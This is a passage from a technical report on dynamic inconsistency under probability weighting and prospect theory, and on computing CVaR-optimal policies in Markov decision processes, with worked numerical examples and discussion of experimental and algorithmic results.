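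w⁺(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp) and w⁻(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp).

The commonly used parameter estimates meet this condition. With Tversky and Kahneman's functions and a loss-aversion ratio of 2.25, it holds even when the chance of winning is 7.2%, so a gamble need not be extremely skewed to be attractive.

The result applies even when the odds are against the agent. A gambler whose wealth drifts downward goes bankrupt with certainty. An investor holding an option that can be exercised at any time never exercises it, even if immediate exercise would be profitable, and ends up with nothing. By contrast, a risk-averse expected-utility agent would leave any fair or unfavourable game at once.

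Barberis's gambler stops within five rounds because the last bet is even and there is no time left to build a skewed gamble from it. A longer game can change this, and so can a skewed bet. Ebert and Strack let the same kind of gambler bet on a single roulette number, which offers a 1 in 37 chance of a large win in one round, and the gambler never stops voluntarily, whatever the time limit. Their result does not readily apply to large, nearly even bets, such as $10,000 hands of blackjack. Since people do sell assets and leave casinos, Ebert and Strack treat the prediction as evidence that combining probability weighting with naivety is unrealistic in many settings.

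### What the reference point adds

The never-stopping result does not depend on the reference point. If the reference point lies below every outcome and utility has no kinks, the agent has rank-dependent utility. Then λ = 1, and the condition requires only that w(p) exceed p for some p. An inverse-S function satisfies this at small probabilities. An agent with linear utility and w(p) = p², which never exceeds p, is risk averse and would leave a fair casino immediately.

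The reference point affects which results lead the agent to change its plan. In the two-toss example, the rank-dependent agent departs from its plan only after a win. After a loss it stops, as planned, because stopping leaves it at −10, whereas betting again is worth −20 + 0.42 × 20 = −11.6.

A prospect-theory agent also departs from the same plan after a loss. It places the weight w⁻(0.5), about 0.45, directly on the loss of 20, so betting again is like losing 9 for sure, which is better than stopping at a loss of 10. Loss aversion multiplies both figures equally, so it does not affect the choice. Diminishing sensitivity makes the agent even more willing to gamble after a loss and less willing after a win. Probability weighting therefore produces the plan to stop after losses, while the reference point helps explain why people keep betting after them instead.

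### Planned and actual stopping

*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) compared plans with behaviour in online experiments and at a brokerage. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2025, but the figures below come from the 2023 working paper.

In the main experiment, 295 people could make fair bets of 50 cents that either doubled the stake or lost it. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three groups:

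- 97 people could make a single bet.
- 99 people received $13 and could make up to 26 bets, stopping whenever they liked.
- 99 people faced the same 26 bets but first set a gain and a loss at which they would stop, and could not change these limits later.

Of the 99 people who could set binding limits, 94 made the first bet, compared with 81 of the 99 who could stop freely. Among people offered only a single bet, the share who took it was at least 20 percentage points lower than in either of these groups. The difference of 13 people between the first two groups suggests that some participants foresaw that they would abandon their plans without binding limits.

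Of the 94 people with binding limits who bet, 84% had set a smaller limit for losses than for gains, and only 7% had done the reverse. Their limits averaged $7.99 for gains and $4.20 for losses. Under these binding plans, winning the first round rather than losing it raised the probability of continuing beyond the third round by 12 percentage points. Among people who could stop freely, a first-round win lowered that probability by 27 points. This 39-point gap between plans and behaviour shrank in later rounds and was mostly not statistically significant after round 12.

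This comparison is between different people, and the groups differed in how many chose to bet. To check whether this could explain the result, Heimer and colleagues assumed that everyone in the free-stopping group who chose not to bet would have planned to stop early after losses. They removed a corresponding number of such plans from the other group, and the planned and actual distributions of winnings still differed significantly.

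A further experiment with 149 people avoided the problem by comparing each person's plan with their own behaviour. Some participants could override their limits, and 81% of those who reached one kept betting. This group had been about as willing to start betting as people with binding limits, so they seem to have overestimated how well they would stick to a non-binding plan.

The brokerage data cover 187,521 traders and about 15.6 million positions, mostly in currencies, between 2013 and 2015. Traders had to set limits for gains and losses when opening a position, but they could revise the limits or close the position at any time. Of these traders, 46% most often set a larger limit for gains than for losses, and 32% most often set a larger limit for losses than for gains. The rest mostly used equal limits, which were the default.

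Traders often moved their loss limits further away as losses grew, and they often closed winning positions before reaching the gain limit. With borrowed money included, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit. By the time positions closed, the median loss limit was 5.46 points larger than the gain limit. Unlike the experiment, these data do not show what traders believed about future prices, so some may have revised their limits because their forecasts changed.

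Heimer and colleagues conclude that cumulative prospect theory fits the pattern best. They reject rank-dependent utility without a reference point because it does not predict both the planned and the actual responses to gains and losses. In the two-toss example, for instance, the rank-dependent agent stops after either result. The traders also behave differently from Ebert and Strack's naive agent, who would never sell. The findings therefore support the idea that probability weighting makes people abandon plans, but not rank-dependent utility as a complete description of behavior.

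### Planning against later selves

Economists often model a sophisticated agent as playing a game against its own later selves. Each self makes the choice at one point and ranks the consequences by its own view of the probabilities. A strategy is an equilibrium if no self would gain by deviating from it, given the other selves' choices.

In a finite tree, the agent can find such a strategy by working backward. After tails in the first example, the later self will take the 4, so the earlier self knows that the coin toss is worth 5.5. If offered 5.55 for certain in place of the toss, a sophisticated agent accepts, but a naive agent refuses because it expects to carry out the plan worth 5.625. Sarin and Wakker list Edi Karni and Zvi Safra's 1990 paper on stopping rules among the works that use this method.

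Unlike a nested agent, the earlier self in this game judges the whole distribution that the later choices will produce. If the 4 were unavailable and tails always led to the gamble, the earlier self would value the toss at 5.625, whereas a nested agent would value it at 2.5 + 0.5² × 7.5 = 4.375.

Working backward one decision at a time is impossible for an investor who trades continuously, because there is no last decision before the end. A choice that lasts for a single instant also has no effect on final wealth. Hu and colleagues therefore consider small changes over short intervals. At time t, the investor adds an amount k to its holdings of risky assets, keeps it there for a period ε, and then returns to the original strategy. Let J be the rank-dependent utility of final wealth as judged at time t. The strategy is an equilibrium if, for every t and k,

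lim sup as ε → 0 of [J(with the change) − J(without it)] / ε ≤ 0.

This means that no brief change brings a gain proportional to its length ε. The condition is weaker than requiring that no change bring any gain, because it allows gains that shrink faster than ε.

Hu and colleagues give conditions under which such a strategy exists and work out the final wealth it produces. They assume that investors can trade to reach any pattern of final wealth, and that average returns and volatilities follow known paths over time. Final wealth then has the same form as in Robert Merton's model of an expected-utility investor. The only difference is that a factor, which may vary over time, multiplies the market price of risk (the extra average return per unit of volatility). This factor depends on the market and the weighting function but not on the utility function.

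The sophisticated investor therefore trades like an expected-utility investor with the same utility function who faces different returns. If the factor is below 1, the sophisticated investor takes less risk than the expected-utility investor would in the actual market. For example, with exponential utility and a single stock, a factor of 0.8 would reduce the amount held in the stock by 20%.

The result requires a weighting function that is strictly increasing, twice differentiable, and not too steep near 0 and 1. Tversky and Kahneman's function meets these conditions, but CVaR's does not because it starts flat and has a kink.

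## Why the best CVaR policy must remember past rewards

CVaR agents, like other rank-dependent agents, reverse their plans because different outcomes make up the worst share λ once a chance event rules out a branch. In a Markov decision process, the best plan may therefore call for different actions after two histories that lead to the same state, so the agent cannot follow that plan by looking only at its current state.

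Suppose λ = 0.5, and a fair coin first pays the agent 20 or 0. Both results lead to the same state, where the agent chooses between 10 for sure and a fair gamble on 0 or 30. It has four plans:

| After winning 20 | After winning nothing | Possible totals (probability) | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 10 | Sure 10 | 10 (½), 30 (½) | 10 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 20, 30, 50 (¼ each) | 10 |
| Gamble | Sure 10 | 10 (½), 20 (¼), 50 (¼) | 10 |
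| Sure 10 | Gamble | 0 (¼), 30 (¾) | 15 |

The best plan takes the sure 10 after a win and gambles after a loss. If the agent also took the sure 10 after a loss, it would end up with 10 in half of all cases, and the worst half would average 10. If it gambles after a loss, it ends up with nothing in a quarter of all cases and 30 in the rest, so the worst half averages 15.

An agent that ignores the first toss cannot do better than 10, even by randomising. If it gambles with probability p whatever the coin paid, the worst half consists of the totals 0, 10 and 20, with probabilities p/4, (1 − p)/2 and p/4. The mean of that half is

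2 × [10 × (1 − p)/2 + 20 × p/4] = 10,

whatever p is.

The best plan also produces a reversal. After losing the toss, an agent that applies CVaR afresh values the gamble at 0, the mean of its worse half, and the sure payment at 10, so it takes the sure payment. A naive agent therefore carries out the plan in the first row, which it valued at 10, and a sophisticated agent would pay up to 5 before the toss to commit itself to the plan in the fourth row. A nested agent also values the problem at 10, but takes the sure payment without any reversal. Counting the 20 or 0 already received doesn't change the fresh evaluation, because a sure amount raises the CVaR of every option equally, so the agent needs to remember that reward only to pursue the objective it had at the start.

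Whether the agent needs memory depends on λ. The plan in the fourth row is best for every λ between 0.375 and 0.875. Below that range the agent can take the 10 every time, and above it should gamble every time. At the extremes, where CVaR approaches the worst case or equals the mean, the agent needs to know only the current state.

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, find a similar pattern in a related problem. Their agent does not know the transition probabilities, and it applies a risk measure to the expected return, which varies with those probabilities. They prove that, among measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and satisfy a monotonicity condition, only the mean, the worst case and the best case always allow an ordinary Bellman equation on the original states. The theorem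 does not cover the coin example, where the agent knows all the probabilities, but there too the problem arises with intermediate attitudes to risk.

### Replacing the tail with a threshold

Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* showed in 2011 how to find the best policy without comparing all possible plans. The paper uses costs and a level τ = 1 − λ. Restated for rewards, its method starts from the earlier formula for CVaR, the highest value of z − E[(z − X)⁺]/λ over all thresholds z, where (z − X)⁺ is the shortfall of X below z. Raising z slightly increases the first term by the same amount and the second by that amount times P(X < z)/λ, so the expression stops rising once the probability of falling below z reaches λ. At that threshold, the second term is the average shortfall in the worst share λ of outcomes, and subtracting it from z gives the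 mean of those outcomes.

An agent looking for the best policy π maximises over policies as well as over z. It can do this in either order:

max over π of CVaR_λ(X) = max over z of { z − (1/λ) · min over π of E[(z − X)⁺] }.

With z fixed, the inner problem is to minimise an expected value. It is still not quite an ordinary decision process, because the shortfall depends on the total reward and the current state may not show how much the agent has already collected. Bäuerle and Ott therefore add to the state the amount of reward the agent still needs. This amount starts at z, and the agent subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives.

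Let Wₙ(x, z) be the smallest expected shortfall the agent can achieve from state x with n steps left and a remaining threshold of z. Then

W₀(x, z) = max(z, 0),

Wₙ(x, z) = β · min over a of E[ Wₙ₋₁(y, (z − r)/β) ],

where the expectation covers the reward r and the next state y. Without discounting, β is 1 and the new threshold is just z − r. With discounting, a reward that arrives one step later counts for only β times as much, so the agent needs more of it. If z is 30, the first reward is 12 and β is 0.9, the remaining 18 becomes a threshold of 18/0.9 = 20 in the next step's units. The factor β in front of the minimum converts the shortfall back.

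Bäuerle and Ott prove that a policy using only the current state and the remaining threshold can do as well as any policy that uses more of the history. Under continuity and compactness conditions, an optimal policy of this kind exists, and for an infinite horizon with discounting it can be stationary in the enlarged state. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use the same construction and explain why the agent also need not randomise. For a given starting threshold, the expected shortfall is linear in the agent's action probabilities, so some single action is at least as good as any mixture.

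### Checking the coin example

With z = 30, the agent still needs 10 if the coin pays 20. The sure payment then leaves no shortfall, while the gamble leaves a shortfall of 10 half the time, or 5 on average. If the coin pays nothing, the agent still needs 30. The sure payment then leaves a shortfall of 20, while the gamble leaves 30 half the time, or 15 on average. The agent therefore takes the sure 10 after a win and gambles after a loss. Its expected shortfall at the start is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so the formula gives 30 − 7.5/0.5 = 15, as in the table of plans.

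To confirm that 30 is the right threshold, the agent repeats the calculation for other values:

| z | After winning 20 | After winning nothing | Expected shortfall | z − shortfall/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | either | sure 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | either | either | 5 | 10 |
| 25 | sure 10 | gamble | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 30 | sure 10 | gamble | 7.5 | 15 |
| 40 | either | gamble | 17.5 | 5 |
| 60 | gamble | gamble | 35 | −10 |

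At z = 10 and z = 20 the agent is indifferent after a win, because the 20 it has won already meets its threshold. At z = 60 no possible total reaches the threshold, so every unit of reward reduces the shortfall equally and the agent prefers the option with the higher mean.

Only the last column depends on the level λ. Once the agent knows the smallest shortfall for every z, it can find the best plan for another λ by repeating the final step. For λ = 0.25, the best threshold is 10, with a CVaR of 10, and the agent can take the sure payment both times. For λ = 1, any threshold of 50 or more gives a CVaR of 25, which is the highest mean of any plan.

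The agent can compute the extra variable itself by subtracting the rewards it observes. The algorithm in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) learns the transition probabilities by acting in the original process, and the only extra variable it tracks is a "residual budget." *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) similarly tracks accumulated cost for static risk measures more generally.

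### Is an agent with a fixed threshold consistent?

Bäuerle and Ott also offer a "time-consistent interpretation" of CVaR, in which the agent chooses z directly instead of λ. It then minimises its expected shortfall below z, which is the same as maximising expected utility with

u(x) = min(x, z).

This utility function rises linearly with reward up to a kink at z and is flat above it. Like any expected-utility agent, this one has no reason to abandon its plan. Bäuerle and Ott note that the rest of its policy stays optimal at each later step, judged by the remaining threshold, and that its decisions do not depend on scenarios it knows cannot happen.

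In the coin example, an agent with z = 30 that loses the toss values the gamble at 0.5 × 30 = 15 and the sure payment at 10, so it gambles. An agent that applies CVaR afresh at the same node chooses a new threshold. If it kept 30, it would also gamble, because the gamble would score 30 − 15/0.5 = 0 and the sure payment 30 − 20/0.5 = −10. The highest score available is 10, from the sure payment with a threshold of 10, so the agent takes the sure payment only because it chooses the threshold again.

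The interpretation therefore shows that a consistent agent could follow the CVaR-optimal policy. CVaR itself remains inconsistent, because at the later node it still ranks the sure payment above the gamble. An agent with a fixed λ can stick to its plan by keeping the first threshold, but that threshold came from comparing whole plans, including what they pay after a win. If a win paid 5 instead of 20, the best plan would take the sure 10 after a loss. So whether the agent gambles after losing depends on what it would have received had it won. Like a resolute agent, it follows its original plan at the expense of consequentialism.

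An agent could choose z without looking at the other branches, but it would then no longer have a CVaR agent's attitude to risk. Adding a sure 100 to every total leaves a CVaR agent's choices unchanged, but it puts an agent with z = 30 past its threshold in every case, so that agent no longer cares what it does. Bäuerle and Ott call fixing z an approximation, and add that, under some assumptions, the resulting policy also maximises CVaR at some level. In the coin example, any threshold between 20 and 40 leads to the plan that is best for λ between 0.375 and 0.875. In another problem, the same threshold would correspond to different levels.

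Their own example of inconsistency is milder than the coin example because it involves a tie. A free first step leads with equal probability to a bad state, where the agent must pay 1 at the next step, or back to the starting state, where it can pay either nothing or 0.5. The discount factor is 0.4 and λ is 0.5. The bad state makes up the worst half of cases, so the mean cost of that half is 0.4 whether or not the agent plans to pay the 0.5. Both plans are therefore among the best at the start, within the policies that depend only on the current state. Once the agent has returned to the starting state, however, paying 0.5 is clearly worse than paying nothing.

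A plan can therefore maximise CVaR and still incur needless costs in the good cases. If the agent sets the threshold at zero, which is one of the best thresholds in this problem, it counts any cost above zero as a shortfall, and the recursion rules out the wasteful plan.

### A casino with favourable odds

Bäuerle and Ott apply their method to a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, winning each with probability 0.8. Before each game, the gambler can bet any whole number of units up to their current capital, and there is no discounting. A gambler who cares only about mean final capital should bet everything every time. This multiplies expected capital by 1.6 per game, bringing it to about 52 units after five games, but the gambler has about a 67% chance of ending with nothing and otherwise ends with 160 units.

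They computed the best policy for twelve levels of CVaR and simulated each policy 100,000 times. For six of these levels, converted to λ, the estimated CVaR of the final capital was as follows:

| λ | Best policy for this λ | Betting everything | Never betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.877 | 36.91 | 36.91 | 5.00 |
| 0.716 | 16.72 | 9.13 | 5.00 |
| 0.508 | 12.31 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.339 | 8.19 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
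| 0.124 | 5.70 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.025 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

At λ = 0.877 the gambler still bets everything. As λ falls, the range of final results narrows and ruin becomes less likely, until at λ = 0.025 the gambler refuses every bet despite the excellent odds. Betting everything leads to ruin with 67% probability, so its CVaR is zero once λ falls below 0.67.

The gambler in this game needs less memory than the agent in the coin example. Its current capital already reflects all its wins and losses, so the gambler can use it to work out how much more it needs to reach a fixed final target in the games left. It would need a separate record of past wins and losses if it spent its winnings along the way, or if a state described only the game on offer.

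### What the calculation costs

Adding a continuous variable turns each state into infinitely many. In a short problem, the agent can limit itself to the thresholds it can reach, but their number may grow quickly. If each step gives one of two rewards, ten steps without discounting produce only 11 different totals. With discounting, the total also depends on the order of the rewards, so there can be as many as 1,024.

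A second difficulty is that a search over z can stop too early. For any one policy, z − E[(z − X)⁺]/λ is concave in z, so it has no separate peaks. But the agent uses the best policy for each z, and the maximum of several concave curves can have several peaks or flat stretches. In the coin example, the value is 10 for every z from 10 to 20 and reaches 15 only at z = 30. A search that stops when small changes in z bring no improvement could settle on z = 15 and miss the best plan.

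Bäuerle and Ott report the same lack of convexity in the casino problem and describe the practical computation as "quite hard", since testing each threshold means solving a whole decision process. In a finite problem, the agent needs to test only the possible totals of its policies, because the best threshold is always one of them. In general, the agent can use Bäuerle and Ott's limit on how steep the function can be. Converted to λ, this limit means that a change in z changes the result by at most (1 + λ)/λ times as much. This factor is 3 at λ = 0.5 and 41 at λ = 0.025, so when thresholds range over 100 units, an evenly spaced grid needs about 150 points in the first case and 2,050 in the second to guarantee an error of at most 1.

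These costs help explain why other researchers have tried to track a changing risk level instead of past rewards.

### Giving feedback before the end

Bäuerle and Ott's enlarged process is also difficult for algorithms that learn from experience, because the agent gets no feedback until the end, when it learns its shortfall. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that this makes it hard to work out which earlier action was responsible for the result. With an infinite horizon, the agent effectively gets no feedback at all.

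The correct solution satisfies the recursion for the infinite problem, but Bäuerle and Ott's guarantee holds only within a narrow class of functions. These functions are unbounded because the shortfall grows without limit as the threshold does. Muni and colleagues prove that the only bounded solution is zero everywhere. The recursion contains no reward term and only multiplies an expected future value by β, so it maps a table of zeros to itself and shrinks any other bounded table toward zero with each round. Learning algorithms commonly start from a table of zeros, and here the values would stay at zero.

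Their remedy is to credit the agent at each step with the amount by which it has reduced its shortfall:

r̃ = z⁺ − (z − r)⁺,

where z is the remaining threshold before the reward r arrives. In the coin example with z = 30, a win of 20 earns a credit of 20, and the sure 10 that follows earns 10 more. If the agent gambled after the win and received 30, it would still earn only 10, because it needed no more than that. After a loss, the gamble earns 30 or nothing. The best plan therefore has an expected credit of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 15 = 22.5, exactly the starting threshold minus the expected shortfall of 7.5.

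The same cancellation happens in every problem. Each step's credit is the old shortfall minus the new one, so the discounted sum leaves only the starting and final shortfalls. The starting shortfall is the same for every policy, so the new credits don't change how policies rank. Muni and colleagues illustrate this with a threshold of 0, a discount factor of 0.5 and rewards of 1, −3 and 1. The older scheme gives the agent 0 at every step, while the new one gives 0, −1 and 1. The discounted sum of these credits is −0.25, which matches the discounted total of the original rewards, 0.25 below the threshold.

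With these credits the value function stays bounded, and repeated application of the recursion converges to it from any bounded starting point. Thresholds beyond the largest possible total in either direction can be ignored, since they do not affect the best policy. Muni and colleagues then replace the remaining range with an evenly spaced grid. When all rewards are zero or negative, rounding thresholds one way gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding them the other way gives an upper bound. (A problem with positive rewards can be brought into this form by subtracting a constant from every reward.)

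For a grid with spacing Δ, each bound lies within

β · Δ / [(1 − β) · λ]

of the true value. Suppose β = 0.9 and each step costs at most 1, so that total discounted cost lies between 0 and 10. A spacing of 0.01 then guarantees an error of at most 0.18 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.01 the guarantee is only 9, nearly the whole range of outcomes. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the formula offers little assurance to an agent that cares about very rare disasters.

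A reward has the same known effect on any threshold, so the learning version of the algorithm uses each observed transition to update its estimates for every threshold on the grid. A single run also yields policies for all levels of λ.

Muni and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated robot crossing a grid. Each move carried a penalty of 1, entering a crater carried a penalty of 10, and the robot sometimes slipped the wrong way. They used 5,000 thresholds, repeated the training ten times, and ran each policy 10,000 times. At low λ, the policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, and the robot increasingly took a longer route with less risk of falling into a crater.

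The learned policies closely matched those computed from known probabilities, except for λ between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches routes. The test used a small problem, with a separate table entry for each state and threshold. Muni and colleagues leave larger problems, which would need neural networks or other approximations, to future work.

### Discounting that changes over time

Dividing the remaining threshold by β works because exponential discounting shrinks rewards by the same factor at every step. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away might have weight 1/(1 + t). The first step of delay then halves the weight, while the tenth reduces it only to 10/11 of its previous value.

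*Decoupling Time and Risk* handles this by dividing by the current step's factor. The policy must then depend on the time as well as the state and the accumulated reward. For a known finite horizon, the agent can compute that policy backward from the last step and then search a grid for the best starting value, much as Bäuerle and Ott do. The method works for CVaR and other criteria that a search over one number can turn into expected utility.

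The paper describes its policies as time-consistent, which needs the same qualification as the fixed threshold. Suppose an agent can have $1 on day 365 or $1.10 a day later, and gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). On day 0, it prefers to wait for the $1.10, because 1.10/367 is more than 1/366. If it starts its discounting afresh on day 365, it compares $1 with 1.10/2 = $0.55 and takes the dollar. The policy computed by the method avoids this reversal and waits, because it continues to weight rewards by their distance from day 0. An agent that always discounts from the present would still want to change its mind.

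### More than one threshold

CVaR ignores everything above its threshold, which may seem too extreme. A spectral risk measure averages CVaR over several levels, so every outcome can count, and the worst count most. In this report's terms, it is rank-dependent utility with linear u and continuous convex w. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) extends the threshold method to these measures, provided that w has a bounded slope.

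If an agent averages CVaR at three levels, it needs three thresholds, and its utility function has three kinks. For a general w the agent searches over all increasing concave utility functions:

value of X = max over u of { E[u(X)] − k(u) },

where k(u) depends on u and w but not on the agent's policy. As before, the agent can exchange the two maximisations, solve an expected-utility problem for each u, and then look for the best u. Bäuerle and Glauner add that the same approach works if the agent also has a curved utility function of its own. It therefore covers many pessimistic rank-dependent agents, but not those with the inverse-S weighting functions found in experiments.

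It covers the earlier agent with w(p) = p², which planned to take a fair gamble on 0 or 10 after tails and then took a sure 4 instead. The best u for its original plan rises by 1.5 for each unit between 0 and 10 and is flat above 10. If the agent kept this function after tails, it would value the gamble at 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 and the sure 4 at 6, so it would gamble as planned. The agent changes its mind because a different u becomes best when it evaluates the remaining options afresh.

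The extension makes the calculation much harder because the enlarged state needs two extra variables, the accumulated reward and the current discount factor. CVaR needs only one because rescaling the reward and the threshold together rescales the shortfall by the same factor, which is not true of utility functions in general. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses the same two variables in a learning algorithm for spectral measures.

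The outer search also grows from one number to a whole function. Bäuerle and Glauner approximate u by straight segments between m evenly spaced points and prove that the resulting error is at most

2 × (steepest slope of w) × (range of totals) / (m − 1).

For w(p) = p², whose steepest slope is 2, and totals between 0 and 100, an error of at most 1 requires 401 points. The agent must choose the values at all these points together. This problem isn't convex either, so Bäuerle and Glauner suggest a global search method such as simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

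## Tracking a risk level instead of past rewards

Several research groups tried having the agent remember a changing risk level instead of a running total of rewards, because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the total can range as widely as the rewards do. They built on a formula that gives the correct CVaR of a fixed plan but can fail when the agent uses it to choose a plan.

### How CVaR splits across branches

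Suppose the next state is s with probability p(s), and the agent has already decided what it will do in each state. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler proved that

CVaR_λ(X) = min over ζ of Σ_s ζ(s) · CVaR_{λζ(s)/p(s)}(X | s),

where ζ is a probability distribution over the next states with λζ(s) ≤ p(s) for every s. The formula evaluates each state at its own level, λζ(s)/p(s), which this condition keeps at or below 1.

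At the minimum, ζ(s) is the share of the agent's worst outcomes that come after state s. Suppose λ is 0.1, and 80% of the worst tenth of outcomes come after a state that occurs with probability 0.2. These outcomes have a total probability of 0.08, which is 40% of the state's probability, so the level there is 0.4. The level rises after bad news because a larger fraction of the remaining outcomes is among the worst overall, and it falls after good news because only the very worst of the remaining outcomes are.

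In the earlier coin example, the best plan at λ = 0.5 was to gamble after losing the toss. Under that plan, all outcomes after a loss belong to the worst half, so the level rises to 1 after a loss. At level 1 the agent compares means, so it prefers the fair gamble on 0 or 30, with a mean of 15, to the sure 10. An agent that instead reapplies CVaR at level 0.5 after the loss abandons the plan and takes the sure 10.

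*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof of the formula. The proof starts from CVaR's worst-case form, the lowest mean attainable when each outcome's probability is at most 1/λ times its true value. This minimum can be found by first choosing how much probability ζ(s) to put on each state, and then how to spread it over the outcomes within the state. Both steps are minimisations, so the split does not change the answer. The limit on probabilities within state s then becomes the one for CVaR at level λζ(s)/p(s).

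### From evaluating a plan to choosing one

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and three co-authors turned the formula into an algorithm for finding the best plan. They enlarged the state x with the current level y and used the recursion

V(x, y) = max over a of min over ζ of Σ_x′ ζ(x′) · [ r(x, a, x′) + β · V(x′, yζ(x′)/q(x′ | x, a)) ],

where ζ must satisfy yζ(x′) ≤ q(x′ | x, a). The agent starts at y = λ. After each move it multiplies its level by ζ(x′)/q(x′ | x, a) and looks up the action for its new state and level.

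The same grid of levels can work for any problem, however large the rewards. Researchers also believed that a single calculation would give the best policy for every starting level.

The difficulty already appears when an agent reaches a random state and acts only once. The best CVaR it can achieve is

max over policies of min over ζ of Σ_s ζ(s) · CVaR_{λζ(s)/p(s)}(X | s).

Chow and co-authors' method instead calculates

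min over ζ of Σ_s ζ(s) · [ max over a of CVaR_{λζ(s)/p(s)}(X | s, a) ].

They assumed that the two are equal, but the second can be higher. It can never be lower, because it lets the agent choose its action after ζ is known.

### A problem worth 0 that the formula values at 4

Hau and colleagues show this with λ = 0.5 and two equally likely states. In state 1 the agent chooses between a safe action that yields 0 and a risky one that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. State 2 involves no choice and gives the agent a reward of 10.

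- If the agent plans to play safe, it ends up with 0 or 10, each half the time. The worst half is all zeros, so CVaR is 0.
- If it plans to take the risk, it ends up with −50, 10 or 100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The worst half consists of the whole 0.2 at −50 and another 0.3 at 10, so CVaR is (−10 + 3)/0.5 = −14.

The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0. Randomising between the two actions cannot raise it, because the CVaR of a mixture never exceeds the average of the separate CVaRs.

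In the exchanged formula, let ζ be the weight on state 1. Since λ and the probability of state 1 are both 0.5, the risk level in state 1 is also ζ. The safe action scores 10(1 − ζ). The risky action scores 10 − 60ζ for ζ up to 0.4, because only the outcome −50 counts in state 1. For larger ζ, some of the outcome 100 also counts, and the risky action scores 90ζ − 50.

| Weight ζ on state 1 | Safe action | Risky action | Higher of the two |
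|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The lowest scores in the safe and risky columns, 0 and −14, are the true CVaRs of the two plans. The exchanged formula takes the higher score in each row and then the lowest of these, which is 4. A finer grid would still give 4, because that is the minimum over every ζ between 0 and 1.

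The two actions tie at ζ = 0.6, so the formula does not determine which one the agent should take. The agent gets a CVaR of 0 or −14, depending on how it breaks the tie.

### Why the exchange fails

To achieve the value 4, the agent would have to play safe whenever ζ is below 0.6 and take the risk whenever it is above. But the agent cannot observe ζ before it acts, because ζ is part of the calculation that evaluates a plan and depends on which plan the agent has chosen. The minimising ζ is 1 for the safe plan and 0.4 for the risky one. The exchanged formula avoids the low scores at both values by taking the risk at ζ = 1 and playing safe at ζ = 0.4.

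We can think of ζ as the move of an opponent who wants the agent to do badly. In the true CVaR, the opponent responds to the agent's plan, whereas in the exchanged formula, the agent responds to the opponent. In many games, a player who moves first can remove the disadvantage of doing so by randomising. That doesn't work here, because CVaR treats the agent's randomising as another source of chance, so the opponent can respond separately to each action the agent draws. An agent that takes the risk 10% of the time has a CVaR of −1.4. If its score were the average of the scores for each action, it would be at least 4 whatever the opponent did.

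The exchange does not always cause an error. In the coin example, the exchanged formula gives the correct value, 15. But when the formula is wrong, it always overestimates what the agent can achieve, which is more dangerous than underestimating it for an agent that wants protection from bad outcomes.

In a second example, Hau and colleagues show that the algorithm can return the wrong plan even when the true ranking has no ties. At λ = 0.5, the formula gives 100, but the plan it selects has a CVaR of 0, while a third action would have given 50. The algorithm never selects that third action, even though it is the only best choice for λ between 0.375 and 0.6875. Changing the rewards and probabilities can make the loss arbitrarily large and produce it at any risk level strictly between 0 and 1.

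### Two incompatible levels in the same state

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Mathieu Godbout and Audrey Durand explain the error by asking when the recursion correctly evaluates a policy that depends on the level. The true CVaR minimises over reweightings of complete histories, while the recursion minimises over reweightings at each step. Multiplying the step-by-step weights along a history always gives a valid reweighting of histories. The recursion therefore never underestimates CVaR, but it overestimates it if no combination of step-by-step weights reproduces the worst reweighting of histories.

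For the two values to match, the agent must be able to assign a level to every point in every possible history, subject to three conditions:

- The level starts at λ and ends at λ times the weight that the true CVaR calculation puts on the complete history.
- At each step, the average of the possible next levels, weighted by their true probabilities, equals the current level.
- At each assigned level, the policy prescribes the action that the agent actually takes in that history.

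The last two conditions can conflict, as they do in the problem worth 0. Suppose the policy takes the safe action in state 1 at levels up to 0.6 and the risky action above that. The recursion sets the level in state 1 at 0.6, so the agent takes the safe action. But then the whole worst half of outcomes comes from state 1, so the level there should be 1, where the policy prescribes the risky action. No assignment of levels satisfies all three conditions, and the recursion gives a value of 4 for a plan whose CVaR is 0.

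This conflict cannot arise for a policy that ignores the risk level, because such a policy prescribes the same action at every level. The recursion therefore evaluates it correctly, which agrees with Hau and colleagues' proof. They suspect that earlier researchers missed the problem because the method works for evaluating fixed policies.

Godbout and Durand also prove that in some problems, no single policy based on the state and current level is best for every starting level. In Hau and colleagues' second example, the best plans for λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state at level 0.5, but each requires a different action there. Godbout and Durand recommend computing a separate policy for each λ that matters. They regard handling all levels at once as a major advantage that the running-total method lacks. This seems to underrate the running-total method, because its table of expected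 shortfalls also works for every λ.

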